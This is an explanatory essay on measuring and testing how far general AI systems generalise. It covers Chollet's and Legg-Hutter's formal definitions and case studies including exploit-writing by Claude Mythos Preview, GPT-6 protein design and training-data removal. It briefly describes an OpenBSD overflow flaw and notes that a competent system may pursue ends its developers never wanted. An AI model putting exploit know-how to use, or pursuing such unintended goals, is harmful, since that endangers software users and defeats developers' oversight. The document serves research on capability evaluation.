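# How far general AI systems generalise beyond what their developers intended, and how to test it

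## What does it mean for an AI system to generalise beyond what its developers intended?

Generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those it has met before. The term comes from statistics, where it describes how well a model performs on data that was not used to fit it. It has a wider meaning in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers no longer build their leading systems for a single job. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude draft letters, repair software and operate computers, and customers use them for tasks that their developers never tried. Whether a system generalises to those tasks depends partly on how well it performs on them and partly on what counts as "new".

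### How developers make a general system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of general AI systems into stages. The core of such a system is a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. A language model is trained to predict the next word. Nobody sorts the text by task, so examples from law, cookery and programming are mixed together.

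Pre-training produces a base model with broad information but no particular task. Post-training then prepares it for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples they select. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives a reward or penalty for each one. The reward can be based on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers then place the model inside a harness, the software that gives it inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The experts observe that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Post-training is the stage at which developers choose tasks deliberately.

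Developers train and tune a system for a chosen range of tasks and conditions, called the target distribution. Any difference between that range and the tasks customers give the system is a distribution shift. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the usual practice as post-training on a curated suite of tasks and expecting the gains to transfer to a broader and qualitatively different set of uses, but no robust technique ensures that they do.

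Developers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct results. In the classic procedure, they collect examples of a task, train the system on most of them and test it on the rest. A good score shows that the system can handle new examples of the same kind, but not that it can handle other kinds. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, judged that this procedure had worked well for making narrow experts, but attributed much of the poor generalisation of existing systems to training on single tasks.

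### New to the system, or new to its developers too

A situation can be new to a program but familiar to its developer. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered before. An image classifier's error rate on pictures outside its training set measures this ability. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

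Suppose an engineer studies a few hundred pictures and writes sorting rules by hand instead of training a model. The program has learned from no pictures, so every picture is new to it, but it would be absurd to credit it with generalisation for that reason. A fair test uses pictures that the engineer hasn't studied either. Chollet notes that being new to both the system and its developer is the same as being new to the system, if the developer counts as part of the system.

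In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Evans knew the form of the puzzles in advance, so he could work out the abstract solution himself and put it into code. Chollet argues that with programs of this type, the developers, rather than the AI, are solving the test. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not fix this problem if developers know the tasks and can prepare for them.

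### Four degrees of generalisation

Chollet also ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle, and later in the same work formalises the idea mathematically. The lowest level is the absence of generalisation. Examples are a noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every possible position and a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness. Both work on inputs they have never processed before, but nothing about those inputs was unknown in advance.

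Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on a dense sample of that distribution. Chollet's example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in small photographs after training on many labelled ones. Machine learning researchers had pursued this form of generalisation from the 1950s up to the time Chollet was writing.

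A system has broad generalisation, or flexibility, if it can handle a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. Examples would be a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2019, Chollet thought that arguably no existing AI system had this ability.

Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks across a wide range of domains, where the tasks share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet could give only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, as an example. People adapt quickly to novelty within their own lives. They also manage situations that no human faced during the species' evolution, so they show developer-aware generalisation too, if evolution is treated as the developer. Chollet reserves "generality" for extreme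 generalisation across the span of human experience.

The ranking is qualitative, and the boundary between local and broad generalisation is soft. Where a system falls depends on how densely its training sampled the tasks in question, which an observer may not know. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, publishes puzzle benchmarks meant to test adaptation to new problems. Its 2026 paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how a developer could blur the boundary by having a model generate more puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The training then covers that type of puzzle so densely that the model needs little or no adaptation at test time. This looks like flexibility from the outside, but on Chollet's definitions it is robustness over a very large sample.

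That possibility does not mean that all recent progress comes from practice. The foundation accepts that current reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, adapt to tasks further from their training than earlier models could, but it says they still need extensive knowledge of the domain.

### Where a skill comes from

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a related contrast between two ways of acquiring a skill. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which engineers still had to design every application. The programs that had mastered Go and StarCraft by then fit this approach, since they performed well only on games in which they had vast experience. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific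 training by drawing on what it learned from other tasks. Ngo's example was GPT-2, which its developers trained to predict words and which then did well on several language tests without any training aimed at them. Human adults are another example, since evolution and childhood prepared them on activities quite unlike their jobs.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well where data are plentiful, perhaps for most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, but gave running a company as a counterexample. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its rivals and its government, and on how all of these will change over decades. The job is too broad to simulate in full, and there are too few chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps. A system that could do it would more likely have learned to plan and to learn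 quickly by training on other tasks with plentiful data.

Ngo presented the two approaches as ends of a continuum, because how people divide activity into tasks is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a Go program that trains against itself meets opponents with a different style when it plays humans. Playing itself and playing humans could count as one task, or as two tasks with transfer between them. Today's systems fall between the two ends because they are pre-trained on very broad data and then trained with reinforcement learning on selected tasks. A given skill may come partly from both kinds of training.

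### Outside the training data, outside the plan

A task can be called "outside" what a system was made for either because the training data didn't include it or because the developers didn't plan for it. Often both are true, but not always.

| | Developers planned for it | Developers did not plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training covered it** | Repairing code until automatic tests pass | Translating French with a model built on English web pages |
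| **Training hardly covered it** | Running a business for months | Playing a newly invented, unpublished game |

Code repair is a clear example of local generalisation. Developers want systems to repair code, the internet is full of programs to learn from, and an automatic check can reward every successful repair. The system will have seen similar faults even if a particular one is new.

French translation is the best-documented example of a skill that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about eight million documents, collected from links that Reddit users had rated well, and deliberately removed pages that were not in English. When they gave the model a few pairs of English and French sentences and then a French sentence to translate, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. It beat several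 systems designed to learn translation without paired texts, though the best such system scored 33.5. Translating from English to French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using an automatically compiled dictionary.

The result surprised the researchers, who searched their data for an explanation. They found that about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier projects had used. Some of it consisted of French phrases quoted in English articles with a translation alongside. The model had therefore had some training in translation, although the researchers had not provided for it. The skill was only partly unplanned, because they hoped that a model would pick up tasks from examples scattered through web text, and they chose to test translation.

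A more recent candidate is recognising authors by their style. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had named Piper as the most likely author of 125 unpublished words. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Piper ruled out the obvious leak by switching off the model's memory and having a friend repeat the test on another computer. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result despite having a far smaller public profile. Both writers had published online, so their writing was probably in the training data. Neither account settles whether Anthropic trained for the skill, so people outside the company can't yet tell which column of the table's upper row the example belongs in.

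Running a business is the opposite case, because developers clearly have it in mind but have probably hardly trained models to do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, includes results on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. A real business takes months to show whether a decision was sound, so there are few complete examples to learn from. Simulation is faster but leaves out most of what Ngo listed. We can only infer from these difficulties that models have hardly been trained on this task, and a developer that invested heavily in simulated companies could make that false without announcing it.

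Testing the last combination requires tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small studio to make them. The tasks are simple games on a coloured grid, designed not to resemble existing video games, with no instructions or stated goal. The foundation keeps some games private, so developers cannot plan for them individually, but they know the benchmark exists and can prepare for games of its type. The public games are even less secure. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested models on the 25 public games and could not rule out that two of the models, released after the games, had been trained on them. Hiding a game's name does not solve this if a model can recognise the game from the screen.

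### Why the line is hard to draw

Placing a task in the upper or lower row requires knowing what was in the training data. Radford and colleagues could check this because the data were their own. Besides looking for French, they measured what share of the eight-word sequences in common test sets also appeared in their training text, and found an average of 3.2 per cent.

Outsiders cannot do the same for a current commercial system. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The news report *Behold Mythos!* listed the training data and methods of their June predecessors as undisclosed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that without such details, it is hard to tell whether an ability is general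 or rests on memorised examples and shortcuts.

The remaining evidence is indirect, though a model's output occasionally shows familiarity with a test. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on its earlier puzzles, it supplied grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each number stands for. The model's written reasoning used the correct colours anyway. The foundation concluded that the puzzles were well represented in the training data. The inference is strong, but it shows only that the format was in the training data, not how much that exposure raised the model's score.

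The columns of the table are no easier to define, because a developer's intentions can mean the tasks it trained and tested for, the uses it advertises, or everything it permits. Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 for general access under a policy that lists prohibited uses and sets conditions for high-risk ones. Under the broadest definition, anything the policy allows is intended, so almost no lawful use could count as going beyond the developer's intentions, and the question loses its meaning. The narrowest definition, the tasks the developer trained and tested for, corresponds to the target distribution. Its advantage is that it refers to something the developer did, even if only the developer can look it up.

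Customers are poorly placed to judge how far a system has generalised. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a task can be unfamiliar to the user, or absent from any explicit training objective, and still closely resemble material from pre-training. They add that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system can do, so evidence about one configuration may not hold for another.

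### What would count as a failure

If "outside" means absent from the training data, a failure is a loss of skill. The system does well on familiar tasks but markedly worse on unfamiliar ones that are no harder. The comparison must control for difficulty because a low score on a hard task may show only that the task is hard. An error on a task that training covered densely is a reliability problem instead, and more training on similar tasks may well fix it.

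If "outside" means absent from the developers' plans, failure can take two forms. First, the system may be unable to do what a customer asks. That would not be a fault in a specialised product, and Chollet accepts that a score on a fixed task is a good measure when that task is the whole purpose. A product sold for general use can fairly be held to the stricter standard of flexibility. Second, the system may succeed at something that its developers prepared no tests or safeguards for. If Piper's result holds widely, anonymous authors have lost a protection because of a skill that worked as well as it appeared to, and the failure was that the developers did not foresee it.

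A loss of skill harms customers most in business management, in the lower left of the table, because developers offer systems for this use but give them little training for it. Few people would expect a system to succeed at the unpublished game, so a success would be strong evidence of transfer, while a failure would reveal little. A system may also keep its full competence in an unfamiliar setting but apply it to ends its developers never wanted. Counting completed tasks would record this failure of goals as a success.

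## Can the novelty of a task be measured?

A test of transfer needs tasks that are unfamiliar to the system and a way to measure how unfamiliar they are. Chollet proposed a mathematical answer based on a definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to the knowledge and practice that went into it. Nobody can calculate the result for a real system, but the definition separates quantities that an ordinary test score mixes.

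### How developers buy a score

A person who plays chess well must have learned it using general abilities that also help with many other tasks. We can't infer such abilities from a machine's skill at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at a task by building in knowledge or by supplying training data. For example, a program could play a video game using a table that pairs recorded situations with good moves. In a new situation, it would copy the move from the most similar entry. With enough entries, it could master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data. But adding entries would not improve its ability to generalise, which depends only on the fixed rule for judging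 similarity.

OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, came close to this in practice. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to win.

### Generalisation difficulty

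The formal account distinguishes a learner from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the learner encounters situations, responds to them and receives feedback, and this sequence is its curriculum. It then outputs a fixed skill program, which is tested on further situations in an evaluation phase. The learner's scope is the set of tasks that people value and that it can learn to a sufficient standard.

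Chollet measures novelty by comparing the lengths of programs. The algorithmic complexity of a program, written H, is the length in bits of the shortest description that produces it on a fixed reference computer. Its relative complexity is the length still needed when another program is available as a starting point.

Two programs matter here. The solution is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in evaluation. The training solution is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution's description that the training solution does not supply:

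generalisation difficulty = H(solution, given the training solution) ÷ H(solution)

The wording in the paper calls this the share "explained by" the training solution, but the formula gives the unexplained share.

Suppose a solution needs 1,000 bits. If 200 bits remain once the training solution is known, the difficulty is 0.2, and the learner only has to lightly edit what worked in training. If 900 bits remain, the difficulty is 0.9, and the learner must find nearly all of the solution elsewhere. At a difficulty of zero, the simplest program that fits the training situations also passes the evaluation, so the task does not test generalisation.

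The simplest rule that fits past data can fail on new cases. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right, but it is longer. To prepare for uncertain future cases, a learner therefore has to keep information that it didn't need to fit the earlier ones.

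This version of the measure leaves out what engineers built into the system before training. The developer-aware version counts only the information that neither the training solution nor the initial system supplies. If engineers built in 300 of the 900 bits missing from the training solution, the difficulty falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

### What the full formula rewards

The formula needs two more quantities, both expressed as shares of the solution's length. Priors are the part of the solution that the initial system already contains. Experience is the information received in training that is relevant to the solution and new to the learner. Repetition counts as experience if the learner failed to absorb the material earlier, but practice after it has learned the material does not. For each task, the core of the formula is:

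skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet weights this by how much people value the task, takes the expected result over the curricula that lead to success, and averages over all tasks in the scope. A learner that succeeds only under some curricula therefore scores lower.

The invented task can show the effect. All three systems below reach the same skill on it.

| System | Priors | Experience | Developer-aware difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
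|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mostly hand-coded program | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fast learner learns the 700 bits it lacks the first time it sees them, while the slow learner needs to see much of the material again. The hand-coded program needs hardly any practice, but its engineers had already removed most of the novelty. All three would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

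### Averaging over every possible environment

An older definition makes no deduction for knowledge or practice. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and made the range as wide as they could. An environment here is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. Their measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1:

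universal intelligence = the sum, over all such environments, of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess is one environment, and its weight is small because it is fairly complex. The program fails in almost every other environment, so its total score is very low. A crude learner that only records which actions tend to earn a reward after each observation would score higher.

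Chollet objects that no useful scale is absolute, because human intelligence is specialised. People can find close to the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. On this view, a test of AI has to start from tasks that matter to humans.

The two accounts also treat simplicity differently. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily so that agents score higher if they follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Under Chollet's definition, a task adds nothing to the score if the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is good enough.

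### Where both definitions break down

Neither measure is computable, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary program. A working solution gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two such unknown lengths, and dividing one upper limit by another does not give a limit on the ratio.

Legg and Hutter accept this and reply that a definition need not be a test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the ideal cleanly and approximate it afterwards. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but acknowledged that a practical test does not follow easily from the definition.

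The choice of weights is a deeper problem, because better approximation would not solve it. Description lengths depend on the reference computer, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of computer can overturn the ranking of agents. One possible reference computer gives 99.9 per cent of the total weight to an environment in which one opening move brings full reward for ever and any other brings none. An agent that makes the right opening move then scores above 0.999, however badly it does elsewhere. With a suitable choice of computer, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

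Such computers are contrived, but ruling them out requires an account of what makes a reference computer natural, and Leike and Hutter knew of no successful one. Ordinary reference computers have odd effects too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments describable in 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex.

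Chollet's measure has a milder form of the problem. Changing the reference computer changes any description length by at most a constant, but that constant may not be small compared with a 1,000-bit solution. The measure also depends on openly subjective choices about how much value to place on each task and what level of skill is sufficient.

Large language models add another difficulty, because the formalism assumes that the learner starts afresh on each task with only its priors. If the starting point is a model already trained on much of the web, everything it learned there counts as prior knowledge. That material counts as experience if the starting point is instead the untrained network, but then someone would have to work out which of trillions of training examples were relevant to the task and new to the model at the time. Outsiders don't have the data, and the developer has no method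 for calculating this. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which rules out comparing a web-trained model with a person.

### Should tests measure generality instead?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should perform well on many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent its ability (stability), and that a real inner property called intelligence explains its performance (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only the assumption of generality.

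As part of their case, they compared models' results on ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, with results on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and on tests of question answering, information extraction and coding. Models that did better on ARC were not consistently better elsewhere. They plotted these trends but did not report a correlation coefficient, so the evidence shows a mismatch without measuring its size.

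They also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it succeeds. The second trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" that no finite description can capture. The story shows that engineers can pursue breadth without believing in an inner essence. But only the successful robot practised polo, so the two robots differ in coverage, which means success on a task because training already contained it.

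Dhar and colleagues base their measure on *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), which treated generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50 per cent, but the first is more predictable. Dhar and colleagues define generality as 1 divided by the spread of success over difficulty, which gives about 0.31 for the first system and 0.15 for the second.

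By the same formula, however, a system that solves every task up to 10 scores only 0.11, because its successes are spread more widely. The score therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of capability, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues keep the two separate.

Chollet's position withstands the main argument against it. The objection to benchmarks made of known tasks also applies to generality, because the formula for generality does not distinguish practised tasks from unpractised ones. Chollet's definition also does not depend on a strong form of realism, since he disclaims any "one true" definition in the 2019 paper and ties intelligence to a chosen scope. A buyer who wants to know how reliably a system handles today's work should prefer a broad, representative sample of that work, but testing whether its performance will hold up on tasks that nobody prepared for requires controlling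 for preparation.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a stronger objection to ARC itself, warning that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Chollet held that a good benchmark should predict success on other tasks, and admitted that nobody had yet shown that ARC does.

### Practical stand-ins for novelty

Testers therefore control the formula's inputs without calculating the result. They limit priors by hiding tasks from developers as well as from systems. The original ARC kept 200 of its 1,000 hand-made puzzles private. It limited experience by providing only about three worked examples per puzzle. Secrecy helps keep test items out of training data, where they would cause contamination, but it does not stop developers from training systems on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation also uses a rough check on program length to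 keep its test games distinct from one another.

Chollet acknowledged that ARC did not quantify generalisation, and planned to estimate each puzzle's difficulty from the results of many human solvers. This is only a rough measure of novelty, because a puzzle may be hard for people for other reasons, such as how much they have to hold in memory. Another proposal was to train a system on one game and then measure how much practice it needs to reach a set standard on secret variants. The variants must involve new kinds of play, because new levels of the same game would test only robustness.

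Researchers who control all the training data can grade novelty directly. Gangloff and Hůla (2026) did this in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, using Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid. Each puzzle world adds two to four rules, from a pool of 49, to a common base. They trained a small model of about a million parameters on 500 worlds, then tested it at four increasing levels of novelty: an unseen puzzle from a familiar world, familiar rules in an unfamiliar combination, rules that no training world had contained together, and a new rule. One version of the model received the rules as a short symbolic description, another received two solved puzzles, and a third received no information about the rules.

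On new combinations of known rules, the model solved 99 per cent of puzzles when given the description and 95 per cent when given the examples. The novelty of new rules was harder to classify, because most reused familiar parts. For example, one rule linked rows 1 and 6 with an offset of 3. The model had seen those rows linked with offsets of 1 and 2, and other rows linked with an offset of 3. When a new rule combined parts that had never appeared together in training, the model given the description did worse than the model told nothing, while the model given examples still did better than the model told nothing. Gangloff and Hůla varied how many related combinations the training included and concluded that this exposure, not the model's size, was the limiting factor.

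## Do general systems transfer skills, or has training covered more tasks?

Gangloff and Hůla could trace their model's successes to particular combinations of rules because they had generated every training puzzle themselves. With a commercial system, outsiders see only that it can do something its predecessor could not. The improvement may come from transfer, where the system uses what it learned on some tasks to do better on different ones, or from coverage, where the developer has added similar tasks to the training. The difference matters for tasks that nobody has thought of yet, because a system that transfers well should cope with many of them without anyone first collecting training data for them.

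### Hacking skill as a by-product

Anthropic made the best-known recent claim of an untrained ability in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The ability is writing exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability (a security flaw) in a program. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

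Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting software flaws. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded on 29 more. Carlini and colleagues also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. The UK's AI Security Institute also found in its own tests that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, in a field where performance was already rising quickly.

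Carlini and colleagues set the model to look for vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. This is a good way to rule out remembered answers, because no description of the vulnerabilities could have been in the training data. One that it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The program didn't check where a range of data began, so a number large enough to overflow its storage could count as both too low and too high. This normally impossible combination made the machine crash.

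Although the flaw itself was new, it was a number overflow, a kind of flaw programmers have written about for decades. A model trained on thousands of published cases could find a new one through what Chollet calls local generalisation. Carlini and colleagues' test rules out the possibility that the model had seen this flaw in training, but it can't rule out that training had covered similar ones.

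The word "explicitly" also allows for training on related tasks. Anthropic may have trained the model on public security research, or rewarded it for repairing faulty code, without ever setting exploit-writing as a training task. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help the model patch vulnerabilities also help it exploit them. For example, repairing a memory fault and attacking through it both require understanding how the fault corrupts memory. If the model did transfer skills from one task to the other, the tasks were closely related.

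In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The later model's sudden improvement at exploiting them may have come from a moderate gain in reliability. An exploit works only if every step works, so making each step somewhat more reliable can turn constant failure into frequent success. Anthropic may also have added relevant data between the two models. It reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, not only those for security, which fits its account of general improvement. But adding training tasks in many fields at once would produce the same pattern.

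Epoch AI, a research organisation, discussed the sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. This result does not settle whether the skill transferred or was covered in training, because both models may have gained it from being good at programming or from training on the same public material. The Mythos case is good evidence that a dangerous skill can appear without a developer aiming for it, but the public evidence is close to neutral on whether the skill was outside the training data.

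### Protein design without a protein model

OpenAI's result of November 2026 looks similar at first. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models could use reasoning and ordinary code to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Proteins are chains of chemical units, called amino acids, that fold into three-dimensional shapes. Biologists usually design such proteins with specialised programs such as RFdiffusion, which was trained on known protein structures.

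"Intrinsic" here means that the ability is in the model's own weights, however it got there. The models designed proteins without calling a specialised biology model, but they may have learned the relevant biology in training. Public databases contain more than 200,000 protein structures, and the research literature on protein design is large.

*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the two rounds of laboratory work. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their target, compared with 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper. In the second round, the models kept the shapes of six small antibodies but rewrote the sequences of their binding loops, and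 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

In both rounds, a laboratory tested molecules that had not existed before, so the models cannot simply have recalled the answers to a test. The targets were less novel. The RFdiffusion researchers had already published designed binders for three of the five (PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA) in 2023. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), only nine of the 35 successes were for these three targets, and the other 26 were for IL-17A and VEGF-A. This is weak evidence against copying from that one paper. It would be stronger if the number of designs tested on each target were known, and if IL-17A and VEGF-A were not also among the most studied drug targets.

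The computer benchmarks are weaker evidence of transfer, because their answers may be public. OpenAI warned, according to oaoage, that memorisation may have affected some of them. GPT-6.2 scored 93 per cent at fitting small molecules into proteins, against 50 per cent for the specialised program DiffDock-L. On designing a protein around a fixed structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 per cent, though 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The models were poor at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. A model that had memorised the structure databases should have been good at that, so at least some of the design skill probably came from something other than memorising them.

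In one case the model first proposed how a new protein might interact with IL-7Rα, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow it. This looks like a general skill in programming and physics applied to biology, but it may be a routine the model learned from published design code. It is hard to tell which, because the model's reasoning shows the steps it took but not what it practised beforehand.

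### Removing the data

A developer can learn more by training two versions of a model that differ only in their data. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, reported a comparison of this kind in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights and run it without the company's safeguards. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

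| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The full version gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the released version kept 47.7 of those points, about five-sixths. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore appears not to have depended on hacking data, which supports Carlini and colleagues' account of Mythos Preview. The cuts look more effective when measured by failures, because they doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, a difference that can be easy to miss when scores are near the top of the scale.

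Not all of the five-sixths can count as transfer, though. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Removing attack material from post-training cannot remove what the base had already learned from the web. It is also unclear where cyberattack material ends and ordinary programming begins, since a lesson on fixing a memory fault also teaches where to find one. Moonshot's comparison therefore measures how much extra practice on attack material helps a model that probably already knew a good deal about attacks.

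The gain over K3 also has several possible causes. Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning, run jointly across hundreds of task domains, and has not said how much each domain contributed. Practice at programming may have carried over to hacking, or the extra training may have made the model more persistent with long tasks of any kind.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), proposes that researchers ask whether a task is outside the data for each stage of training, instead of treating all the training data as one set. A coding request in an odd format, for example, may be familiar from pre-training but new in fine-tuning. If the model fails, it lacks practice at following such instructions, not knowledge of code. In these terms, Moonshot made cyberattacks less familiar from the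 last stage of training and left the first stage unchanged.

An experiment on the first stage had a much stronger effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on dangerous biology. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on questions about the removed material, while their general ability hardly changed. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

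So the models could apply their general reading and reasoning skills to a subject they had not been trained on, but they lacked the facts of that subject. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that when a correct answer depends on information that a model's weights neither contain nor imply, such as yesterday's news or a private document, adjusting the weights will help only if it adds that information. Otherwise, the system has to look it up or ask. Factual questions may therefore need training that covers the facts, while tasks that depend on method can succeed by transfer. Exploit-writing and protein design need both factual knowledge and method, which is one reason these cases are so hard to interpret.

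### Training on one subject and testing on another

Academic researchers work with smaller models, but they can choose the training tasks and then test the models on different ones. Much of this work compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to play a card game, in which the player combines four cards arithmetically to make 24, and to find a route through city streets. They then tested it with either the rules or the pictures changed. For example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The table gives scores on the changed tasks, in per cent.

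| Change at test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text: new values for face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation in text: "left" and "right" replace compass directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Card game in images: red suits replace black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images: new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Imitation made the model worse at every changed task, and reinforcement learning made it better. In the most striking result, shown in the second row, the model almost entirely lost its ability to follow directions given as left and right after it had imitated answers that used north and south.

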